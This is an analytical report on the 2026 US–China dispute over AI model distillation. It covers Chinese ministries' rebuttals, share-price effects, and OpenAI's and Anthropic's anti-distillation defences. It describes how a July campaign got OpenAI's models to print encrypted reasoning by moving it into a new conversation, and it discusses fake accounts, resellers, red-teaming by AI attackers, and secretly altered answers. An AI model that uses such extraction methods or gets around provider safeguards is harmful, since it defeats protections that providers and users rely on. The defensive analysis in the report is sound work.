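At the foreign ministry's daily news conference, spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to a foreign reporter's question by urging Washington to honour what the two countries' leaders had agreed and to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance in science and technology and to open cooperation with other countries.

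In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) called this a diplomatic answer to a technical document. Mao had not addressed the allegations against individual companies, the account of how they routed their requests, or the claim that their developers shared premium subscriptions.

The reply from the Ministry of Commerce (2026) was much longer, and English-language reports shortened it. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, omits the ministry's arguments that US companies impose unfair terms on their users and that US security agencies are serving private interests. It also changes a third argument. In the Chinese text, the ministry said that US companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. In the English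 version, "some" US companies had disclosed distilling "a large number of Chinese models". This narrows the claim about the companies and broadens the claim about the models.

The two ministries' defences were somewhat at odds. Mao presented Chinese AI as a home-grown achievement. MOFCOM called distillation "a common practice through which AI models learn from one another" and praised it for helping poorer countries catch up. It rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation but did not deny that Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of US models. Both defences could be true, since a company can do most of its own research and still take some of its training examples from Claude, but they leave open how much the six companies took.

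The agencies had also written that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". MOFCOM did not respond to that allegation, and neither did Mao in the remarks Chinese state media quoted. It was the only one about Beijing's own conduct, so the government could have denied it without speaking for any company.

### "Neither a factual nor a legal basis"

MOFCOM opened with the phrase 于事无凭，于法无据, which means that the accusation has no basis in fact or in law. It offered no evidence that the accusation was factually baseless, though it could have made a reasonable case from public information. The agencies had said that DeepSeek distilled several models at a time before those models existed, and had listed a freely licensed OpenAI model among those Moonshot allegedly distilled. MOFCOM mentioned neither error and named none of the six companies.

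In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that the agencies had "provided no evidence". That is an overstatement, although the agencies did withhold the records behind their claims.

An Bo, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, objected more carefully. He told the paper's Chinese edition that the claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' work did not fit the public evidence, whether or not they had used US models' outputs. *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责* (冯, 2026) reports that An pointed to research that outsiders can verify, in which Chinese companies found ways to train models with fewer chips, lower numerical precision and better designs, and to run the finished models at lower cost.

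An was probably right to dispute the word "core", for which the agencies had offered little support. But An's argument does not rebut the charge of unauthorized distillation, because efficient engineering can explain a company's low training costs without explaining where its post-training examples came from.

MOFCOM did not say which law it had in mind when it said the accusations had no basis in law. The agencies' clearest complaint was that the companies had broken US providers' terms of use, and a breach of contract is not automatically a crime or a theft. *美国指控中国AI企业工业规模蒸馏模型，商务部驳斥称于事无凭于法无据* (2026), a commentary by the WeChat channel 科工力量 republished on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, made this point. It also conceded that if someone opens accounts under a false identity, misuses a means of payment or gets around technical limits, companies can pursue them case by case under contract law,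 anti-fraud law and data rules. False accounts and evasion are much of what Anthropic and the agencies alleged. The commentator therefore objected less to the complaint than to Washington's treating the alleged conduct as a national security threat from Chinese companies in general.

### Do US companies distil Chinese models?

MOFCOM's charge of double standards is the easiest of its claims to check. The ministry argued that China publishes open models that US companies may use, and that US companies distil them extensively, yet Washington calls the same practice an attack when Chinese companies do it. In July, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*, the ministry said only that it "understood" that many US companies had done this. In September it cited the companies' own reports without naming any.

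The best-documented case is Nvidia, the American chip designer, which also publishes AI models. 虎嗅网 recalled that when Nvidia released Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 in 2025, it disclosed that it had used more than 26 million synthetic training examples generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. The examples covered reasoning, programming, mathematics, conversation and the use of software tools. In its technical paper on the model family, Nvidia called R1 a "teacher" and described the process as distillation. Anthropic had counted about 16 million exchanges with Claude in its February accusation against three Chinese companies, so Nvidia's distillation would also count as "industrial" if volume were the only criterion.

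Microsoft has also done this. It fine-tuned Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model released in April 2025, on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to math problems.

Nvidia and Microsoft had permission to distil the Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, and explicitly said that developers could distil it to train other models. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-20b. The two companies therefore did not need to use fake accounts or get around regional blocks.

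| | Nvidia and Microsoft | The six companies, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher models | DeepSeek-R1; for Nvidia also Qwen3 | Mostly closed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Permission to train on outputs | Yes, under open licences | No, except for gpt-oss-20b |
| Access | Open to anyone | Partly through transfer stations and shared accounts |
| Disclosure | In the developers' own publications | None of the alleged campaigns |

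MOFCOM was right that US companies distill Chinese models, but it had not shown that any US developer had done the equivalent of what the agencies described, which would be opening thousands of false accounts to extract training data from a closed Chinese model. The commentary on 虎嗅网 gave no example either. Neither source said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, whose models the agencies said the Chinese companies had distilled, had distilled Chinese models.

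Chinese companies have not always been this permissive. Alibaba's 2023 licence for its first Qwen models barred users from improving other large language models with them or their outputs, the same right that US companies now assert against Alibaba. It later dropped the restriction for many of its models.

The NSA, CISA and FBI had in effect answered the charge of double standards before MOFCOM made it. They accepted distillation as a technique, but objected that Chinese companies had gained "unauthorized access" and broken the terms of use, partly through services that hid who was sending the queries. In the same summary, they also complained that the companies had developed models faster and more cheaply, and that the extraction was "threatening U.S. technological leadership". Licensed distillation could have the same effects. Washington would have had a stronger answer to Beijing if the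 agencies had objected only to the use of false accounts.

In July, according to 虎嗅网, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, OpenAI, Google and others signed an open letter urging policymakers not to confuse lawful model development with misappropriation. The commentator took this as a sign that the US industry was not fully behind its government. But the letter supports Beijing less than that suggests, because the signatories agreed that unlawful extraction from closed models was a problem and asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

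### Regional limits as "overlord clauses"

MOFCOM came closest to addressing the allegation of concealed access when it criticized US companies' terms of use. It said that certain companies abused their competitive advantages by imposing 霸王条款 (literally "overlord clauses"), the usual Chinese expression for one-sided contract terms. It gave broad geographic restrictions as an example and suspected the US agencies of trying to endorse them. The ministry named no company, but Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers fits the description. MOFCOM argued that such limits were unfair, but did not deny that Chinese developers had got around them.

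The terms are certainly one-sided. A Chinese developer cannot negotiate them, and Anthropic's ban applies even to customers who don't intend to distill anything. But one-sided terms are not necessarily an abuse. Competition law generally limits a company's freedom to choose its customers only if the company dominates its market. MOFCOM avoided the term that China's Anti-Monopoly Law uses for this, "dominant market position" (市场支配地位), and used "position of competitive advantage" (竞争优势地位), which is a lower standard.

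Dominance would also be hard to reconcile with the market figures Chinese state media reported that same day. Chen and Li cited data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, for the week of 31 August to 6 September. Developers there had used Chinese models more than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row, and four of the five most-used models were Chinese. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but its customers had many alternatives to Claude.

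Even if the terms are unfair, that alone doesn't entitle a developer to ignore them. A company that considers a supplier's contract abusive can complain to a regulator or buy elsewhere. MOFCOM did not try to defend renting false accounts from a reseller instead.

### Security agencies and commercial interests

MOFCOM also complained that by issuing the advisory through its security agencies, the US was tying the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security and interfering in normal business. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the point in more neutral language to the reporters whose account 冯 published. Liu thought the accusation mattered less than the fact that three agencies had made it together. In Liu's view, a dispute over contracts, intellectual property and competition had become one about national security, and Washington now seemed to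 regard frontier models as strategic assets and not merely as commercial software.

This is partly true. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the government for help, some of the agencies' details match what Anthropic had already published, and the recommended defences would protect both companies' revenue. But CISA routinely warns private companies about foreign threats, and the companies it helps nearly always have a commercial interest in the help. The advice is also voluntary, so "interference" is a strong word for it.

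On 虎嗅网, the commentator set out the commercial motive in numbers. OpenAI was aiming for a stock market value of up to $1 trillion, and investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. With profits at a quarter of revenue, and a share price of thirty times annual profits, OpenAI would need about $133 billion in revenue a year to justify its valuation and Anthropic about $267 billion. To earn that much, the argument runs, they must keep selling closed models at high prices, and Chinese competitors are making this difficult:

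| Model | Price per million tokens of input | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash | $0.15 | $0.47 |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |

The commentator also cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the lead of the best US model over the best Chinese one at 2.7 per cent in March. Private investors spent $285.9 billion on US AI in 2025, about 23 times as much as on Chinese AI. Customers who can get most of the performance at a fraction of the price may not think the rest is worth paying for.

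All this shows that US companies had a motive to complain, but not that their complaint was false. A company losing business to a cheaper rival has reason to exaggerate the rival's misconduct, but also more reason than anyone else to look for it. If distillation helped make the Chinese models cheap, their low prices are part of the harm the US companies are complaining about.

MOFCOM went further and said that the aim was to suppress competition and preserve a US monopoly on computing power and data. The monopoly claim doesn't fit the advisory well, since the agencies gave advice about accounts and answers, not chips. The claim about suppressing competition has better support. The agencies remarked on technological leadership, and Chen and Li quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said at a public discussion that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". But an official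 can want to win the competition and also believe that the other side is cheating, and the advisory contains evidence of both attitudes.

The commentator on 虎嗅网 objected that identity checks, monitoring of unusual traffic and shared intelligence are each ordinary risk management, but together could become a version of the "end-user" checks in chip export controls. Those checks require the seller to find out who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the product. A company's terms of use would then serve as the first layer of an export rule. In September this was a prediction, since the advice was voluntary. But US providers cannot enforce a ban based on nationality without investigating who their customers are, and the transfer stations exist to defeat such investigations.

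### A conditional threat

China's Ministry of Commerce ended its response with an offer and a warning that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the US acted to "contain and suppress Chinese AI companies" under the pretext of fighting distillation. It did not say what the countermeasures would be.

MOFCOM's wording had changed since July, when it promised "all necessary measures" against anything that materially harmed Chinese interests. The September condition was more specific because it mentioned distillation, but it no longer required material harm. Both threats concerned what Washington might do next. MOFCOM announced no penalty for the advisory itself, which suggests that it considered the document an insult and a possible first step, but not yet an act of suppression.

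The offer was to discuss AI "on the principles of equality, mutual benefit, and win-win cooperation" in a dialogue the two presidents had already agreed to hold. Trump and Xi were due to meet within weeks, so neither ministry had much reason to escalate. Stan thought the timing explained some of the tone.

### What the six companies said

Stan wrote on 10 September that, as far as was publicly known, none of the companies had offered a rebuttal of the particulars. None of them appears to have published one since. What some of them had said earlier answered narrower accusations:

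- DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees in 2025 covered the original R1, but not the alleged use of Claude, Gemini and Grok in the months that followed. The company has given no known answer to the advisory.
- Moonshot AI had the fullest denial on record, but it dated from July and concerned only Kimi K3. The agencies added K2 and a much longer list of US models, and Moonshot is not known to have responded.
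- Alibaba, which had given no immediate reply to Anthropic's accusation in June, does not seem to have answered the agencies either. When it announced its quarterly results on 19 November, it did warn of possible harm from a US measure, but this was a new restriction on renting advanced chips in other countries, as Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported for the Associated Press.
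- MiniMax has made no known reply to the advisory.
- StepFun was new to the public accusations, so it had no earlier denial to fall back on. It is not known to have issued one after 8 September.
- Z.AI was in the same position. The brevity of the accusation against it might have made a denial easier, but none is known.

The companies' silence is not an admission, and since they have not explained it, the reasons suggested here are guesswork. A detailed rebuttal would have been awkward for any company that had used US models at all. DeepSeek, for example, could easily have shown that it did not distil GPT-5 before mid-2025, because OpenAI had not yet released it. Reporters would then have asked whether it had distilled Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available, and how it had got access. Once MOFCOM had answered for the whole industry, a company may also have seen little to gain by adding details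 that US officials or lawyers could use.

### Share prices, customers and new models

Investors' reactions are easiest to see in Hong Kong, where MiniMax and Z.AI trade, the latter under its Chinese name, Zhipu (智谱). The financial press there calls them the "two heroes" of large language models. Shares in both companies fell sharply in September, but the advisory may not have been the cause.

The advisory cannot have started the falls, because they began before it was published. *港股齐跌，恒生科技跌超1.6%！* (杜, 2026) reports that Z.AI lost over 10 per cent and MiniMax over 5 per cent on 8 September, but the Hong Kong market closes at four in the morning Washington time, before the agencies published. Investors could first react the next morning, when both shares rose, according to Cailian Press (财联社), a Chinese financial news service. The heavy losses resumed a day later. The closing figures for 10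 and 11 September are from 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.27% 智谱跌超10%* (2026) and *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.6% MINIMAX跌超7%* (2026). Those for later in the month are from 东方财富网's *港股大模型“双雄”齐跳水，智谱、MINIMAX均跌超7%* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型板块走低，MiniMax跌超10%，智谱跌5.5%* (2026).

| Hong Kong trading | Z.AI | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September, before the advisory | Down over 10% | Down over 5% | Down 1.61% |
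| 9 September, morning | Up | Up | – |
| 10 September | Down over 10% | Down over 8% | Down 2.04% |
| 11 September | Down over 3% | Down over 7% | Down 0.23% |
| 15 September, afternoon | Down over 7% | Down over 7% | Lost its earlier gains |
| 28 September, early trading | Down 5.5% | Down over 10% | – |

Over 10 and 11 September together, Z.AI lost more than 12 per cent and MiniMax more than 14, while the technology index lost a little over 2, so something was clearly hurting these two companies in particular. The market reports for those days gave no cause. Investors may have needed a day to digest the advisory, or worried about the sanctions that might follow it. But Z.AI's shares, at least, may have fallen because its half-year results had disappointed investors a week before the advisory, even though it had earned more in six months than in the whole of 2025, according to a headline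 beside 第一财经's *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026). The two companies' shares had also just fallen by 5 and 10 per cent for reasons unrelated to the NSA, so the prices alone cannot show whether the advisory caused the later losses.

Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares to profit if the price falls, do not seem to have expected the advisory. Cailian Press reported that short selling in both companies had roughly halved between 4 and 8 September.

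No customer is known to have left any of the six companies because of the advisory. The OpenRouter figures that Chen and Li cited show strong demand for Chinese models, but they end two days before the advisory came out. They are also a poor guide to demand for the six companies' models, because the most-used model that week was from Tencent, which the agencies had not accused.

Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 per cent from a year earlier, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), in the quarter from July to September, Chan reported. Only the last three weeks of that quarter came after the advisory, so the figure mostly reflects business before it. Still, a consultant told Chan that a significant part of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue came from China, where many businesses had yet to become customers. An American warning is unlikely to drive Chinese customers away,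 and they can't easily switch to Claude.

Alibaba also launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the week of its November results, ten weeks after the advisory. The company may have collected much of the training data before September, so the launch cannot show whether US providers' defences had begun to cut off its access to their models.

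## What US AI companies said and did

Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing much of what the advisory recommended when the three agencies published it. Over the next three months they tightened their defences and described them in more detail. But the measures they described mostly consist of hiding a model's reasoning from all customers and openly refusing requests for it, whereas the agencies had recommended giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

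### What the companies said

The NSA, CISA and FBI are the advisory's only named authors, but they probably had help from US AI companies, because Anthropic had been passing technical indicators to the authorities since at least February. The advisory does not make clear how much of its evidence came from the companies.

Anthropic's public statements that autumn broadly agreed with the agencies'. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, states that overseas laboratories had used distillation "extensively" to keep pace with US companies. The agencies had made the stronger claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic also accused Z.AI of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. The agencies had written very little about Z.AI, so the accusation adds some support to their account, although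 Anthropic competes with Z.AI and may have been the agencies' source.

In February, Google had called distillation of Gemini intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, but had not singled out China. By the end of September, cybersecurity experts at Google and elsewhere were saying that Chinese companies bought thousands of Claude and ChatGPT accounts on black or grey markets, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek targeted and Grok Code Fast-1 among those Moonshot targeted.

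### OpenAI's report on the July campaign

OpenAI made the most detailed new accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, 22 days after the advisory. The events it describes took place in July.

OpenAI shows customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought. Its API also gives developers the full reasoning in encrypted form, so their software can return it to the model later in the same conversation. The operators of the July campaign moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption, compromise a database", or get direct access to stored conversations.

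OpenAI first saw a low level of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 matching prompts from about 4,000 users. That is an average of four each, so a rule against heavy use by a single account would not have caught them. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation that day. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August.

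Some or most of the 16,000 prompts may have failed. Even if they had all worked, they would be far fewer than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February. But the *s1* experiment needed only 1,000 examples of complete reasoning, so the prompts could have been useful even if only a modest share worked.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check it, just as they cannot check the advisory's claims. Johnson reported that OpenAI told CyberScoop it was not sharing more "for security reasons".

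The report also does little to settle the July dispute over Kimi K3, which was about Anthropic's Fable, because OpenAI's evidence concerns its own models. The campaign's peak came a week after Moonshot released K3, too late to have helped train it. The peak also came two days after Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, so if OpenAI's attribution is right, the accusation did not deter the operators.

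OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its controls on new sign-ups, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. It had stopped the campaign six weeks before the advisory, so the advisory cannot have prompted that. The advisory may have influenced OpenAI's decision to publish, but the company also had a good technical reason to wait until it had fixed the flaw.

### Detecting distillers and limiting access

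The agencies' first recommendation was to detect and limit distillation. On 20 November, OpenAI explained how it does this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The fullest press account is *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Some defences apply to single requests. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, using past successful attacks as training examples, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to sort text into categories, check what users send and what the model returns. They also check the instructions the model sends to outside software, because reasoning can leak there without appearing in the answer.

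The other set is meant to find campaigns. OpenAI compares requests and account details to find related accounts, then bans the whole group. It said it was banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number had risen sharply over the summer. Most of that rise probably came before the advisory.

Anthropic has a similar system. 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they started. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic said its false alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for the requests it blocks.

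These systems work better if the provider knows who its customers are. In February Anthropic strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. An address and a foreign credit card are not enough to establish that a customer is allowed, because Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers extends to their foreign subsidiaries. Someone also has to find out who owns the business, a check that customers who buy through a reseller never go through.

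OpenAI tried to close this gap with new usage policies, which took effect on 20 November. Anyone who wants to run a service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models now needs the company's approval, though businesses that only build a model into their own app do not. The policies also forbid customers to use the models to write, grade or select training data for a substitute for OpenAI's AI, even on someone else's behalf. A transfer station that trains nothing itself can no longer argue that the ban on distillation applies only to its clients. The policies came ten weeks after the agencies asked for better oversight of intermediaries. Of all the companies' measures, they are the easiest to read as a response to the advisory, although OpenAI's experience in July would also explain them.

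### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Both started well before the advisory, OpenAI with its first reasoning models, the o-series, and Anthropic with Claude 4 in 2025.

To find out how much protection summaries give, each company distilled its own model in two ways. OpenAI had one of its strongest models, which it called "Astra-class", do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of the reasoning and one on the full text, and then gave both a short period of reinforcement learning. Anthropic made the same comparison with the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the students' scores in per cent.

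| Company and test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.8 | 80.4 |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI: SEC-bench Pro (cybersecurity) | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on the full reasoning clearly gave better results in the table, but OpenAI's scores there come from the setting that let the student models reason longest, about 520,000 tokens by the company's weighted count. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0 per cent against 13.6 per cent for the student trained on full reasoning. A distiller who wants a cheap, quick model may lose little by having only summaries.

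CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes training as a flywheel, in which a model that starts with better examples can solve more problems during reinforcement learning and so learns more from it. OpenAI's results fit this on ExploitBench, where the lead from full reasoning grew from 6.4 points before the reinforcement learning to 9.8 after it. They don't fit on SEC-bench Pro, where the lead shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8.

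The published comparisons also lack a score for the student before any distillation, so readers cannot tell how much it learned from the summaries. If Anthropic's student had started at 40 per cent, for example, summaries alone would have accounted for almost four-fifths of the total gain.

Summarizing a model's reasoning does not protect it if customers can get the original, as happened in July. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, therefore tie each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier part of the conversation, the API discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic has made similar changes, and customers with API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit Claude's earlier context when using the newest Claude models. That date is eight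 days before the advisory, although Anthropic may have chosen it after the advisory was published.

OpenAI tested the new defences by having six AI models attack them. The models had only the information an outside customer would have, and adjusted their approach as they went.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
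| From an earlier question | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
| From the current question | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

At these rates, 16,000 attempts on earlier reasoning would succeed about 8,600 times against the old defences and 32 times against the new ones. But the two columns differ in the model as well as the defences, so the new defences may not account for the whole drop. Human attackers may also think of methods that the six AI models did not.

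Anthropic measured real traffic and reported "early evidence" that distillers were collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data than before. 日本時事新聞 described this as a fall in extraction on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Distillers were already using Claude through other companies' clouds in February, so some may have moved there. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it does not detect. The decline is probably real and large, but the total amount of Claude data reaching Chinese laboratories may have fallen by less.

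### Altering the answers

The agencies' second recommendation, to alter suspected distillers' answers subtly, went further than hiding the reasoning.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, before the advisory, it said that users would be able to see when it intervened against distillation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. It had also added safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. These would make the model less effective without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

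Anthropic had used at least one unannounced measure before. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that a leak of Claude Code's source code revealed that Anthropic's API could silently add fake software tools to the instructions Claude received. Anyone who trained a model on those sessions would be training it partly on false data.

Researchers have tested several ways of altering answers, with mostly discouraging results. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) applied nine defences to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts, then trained a smaller Qwen model on each version of the answers. Jiang also measured how much each defence lowered answer quality for honest users. The table shows the strongest version of each type of defence.

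| Defence | Student's score in mathematics | Student's score in programming | Average loss of quality for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – |
| Rewording every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7.0% |
| Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 9.8% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 4.6% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 31.1% |

Rewording did not protect the teacher, and the student did slightly better in mathematics. Wrong answers mainly made the student a little worse at conversation. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in mathematics. It also harmed users by far the most, because the teacher's score in mathematics fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent.

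That drawback would be smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models still reason in full before answering and give the customer a complete answer. Jiang's distiller asked each question only once and did not check the answers, so a more careful one would probably have suffered less. But both of Jiang's models came from the same family, which may have made distillation easier.

More selective methods do somewhat better. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes rewriting the reasoning so that people can still follow it but a student model learns less from it. A 32-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.17 to 46.88 per cent, a difference of about two problems out of thirty. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) criticizes earlier methods because distillers can detect them or because they make the text unhelpful to real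 users, sometimes turning it into obvious nonsense. It instead alters only the few sentences on which the rest of the reasoning depends, and the text stays coherent.

Whether such a defence works depends on what the distiller can do. Libon and colleagues re-examined one that reduced a student's accuracy by about 40 per cent but also reduced the teacher's by 20 per cent. Small, realistic changes to the assumptions about the distiller reversed the conclusion about whether it worked. They warned that a defence whose effectiveness is overstated could do more harm than having none, because companies and policymakers would rely on it and neglect better ones. This warning also applies to the second recommendation, for which the agencies cited no measurements.

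### A worked example of false alarms

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers if distillers are rare. As an illustration, suppose that a provider has one million accounts and that 100 of them distil. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 100 | 99 |
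| Other customers | 999,900 | about 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,100 |

Only 99 of the roughly 5,100 flagged accounts, about 2 per cent, belong to distillers.

If the provider openly blocks a request, the 5,000 honest customers know that something is wrong and can complain, which also alerts the provider to its detector's mistakes. If it secretly gives them worse answers, they may build those answers into their software or research without finding out. The distillers are more likely to notice, because the agencies say they already run quality checks to detect this defence.

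A lower rate of false alarms helps, but not enough. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the honest accounts, it would still flag about 1,000 of them, and 9 per cent of flagged accounts would be distillers. (Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1 per cent refers to requests, so it isn't directly comparable. A developer who sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked if the errors were spread evenly.)

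Narrowing the search first helps much more. Suppose the provider finds 1,000 accounts that share payment details or network addresses, and all 100 distillers are among them. The original detector would flag 99 distillers and about five other customers, so roughly 95 per cent of the flags would be right. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic put so much work into linking accounts, and why the agencies wanted companies to combine several warning signs. Secret alterations would be easier to defend if a company limited them to such a group and had a person review each case.

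### Sharing intelligence

The third recommendation, to share intelligence across companies, was the least new. OpenAI and its cloud provider, Microsoft, were already working together on suspicious accounts in the autumn of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. Anthropic's February 2026 accusations also drew partly on what industry partners had seen.

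After the July campaign, OpenAI found that other companies' models had the same weakness. It shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers. In its November report, OpenAI advised other developers to keep records of successful attacks, test each new defence against them, and agree with partners on standards for penalizing accounts.

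Anthropic appealed to other model developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build their own defences, arguing that distillers will otherwise move to a less protected model. This gives rivals a practical reason to cooperate, because each company's defences push some of the traffic towards the others. Aggregators seem to be the weak point. They can see when one customer uses several companies' models, which no single developer can, but they earn money from that customer's traffic.

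### Objections and replies

Developers have complained most about hidden reasoning. O'Shei (2026) argued in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI systems that act on their own. He conceded that the chain of thought is not always reliable, but argued that it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, and that without it a faulty process can run longer before anyone stops it. Summaries only partly solve this problem, because they may leave out the step that mattered.

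The new defences also cost developers money. Programs often shorten or edit long conversations, and with OpenAI's newest models this can cause the API to discard the later reasoning. The model then has to redo it, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the history without changing it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations safely. Anthropic acknowledged that some developers had to change their software, that its classifiers occasionally block legitimate requests, and that customers are charged for those requests. OpenAI's November report gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how many of the accounts it bans each week belong to honest customers. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) compared the banning of whole networks to 连坐, the old Chinese practice of punishing people for the crimes of their associates.

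The restrictions matter particularly to researchers, because universities have long distilled commercial models openly. Stanford, for example, trained Alpaca to follow instructions using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's new policies forbid such work only when the aim is to build a substitute for its AI, but a classifier cannot easily detect a researcher's aim. The classifiers also block the kind of prompts that security researchers send when they look for leaks of reasoning, even though OpenAI relied on outside researchers to find a weakness in August.

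Another objection is that the companies are protecting their sales and calling it safety. The companies reply that a distilled model may copy a dangerous skill without the safeguards. OpenAI's experiment partly supports this, since student models trained only on programming and defensive work became better at exploiting software flaws. The experiment did not test whether they would refuse harmful requests. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites other research in which distilled models often lost the teacher's safety training, so the concern is reasonable. But the defences also protect OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI used the report to call for stricter chip export controls and sanctions on foreign distillers.

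Anthropic's stronger reply is that the defences cost it money. It said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens, 许 reported. That token count is hard to reconcile with the advisory, in which the agencies wrote of "billions" of tokens taken from all the US companies together. Anthropic may have counted everything the suspected accounts sent and received, including long prompts, or the agencies may have counted only what they could prove.

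Antitrust law limits how far the companies can cooperate. According to unnamed people cited in The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, the companies were unsure what existing guidance allowed them to share and wanted clearer direction from the government. The article is not a strong source, but the worry is plausible. Sharing technical signs of an attack is routine in cybersecurity, but rivals who agree on which customers to refuse could be accused of a boycott. OpenAI's suggestion that partners align their penalties is closer to such an agreement than sharing network addresses is.

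The oldest objection is that US companies trained their models on other people's work without permission. When OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in early 2025, the technology site Engadget ran the story under the headline *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. OpenAI has long replied that training on publicly available material is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Courts have partly supported the companies. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

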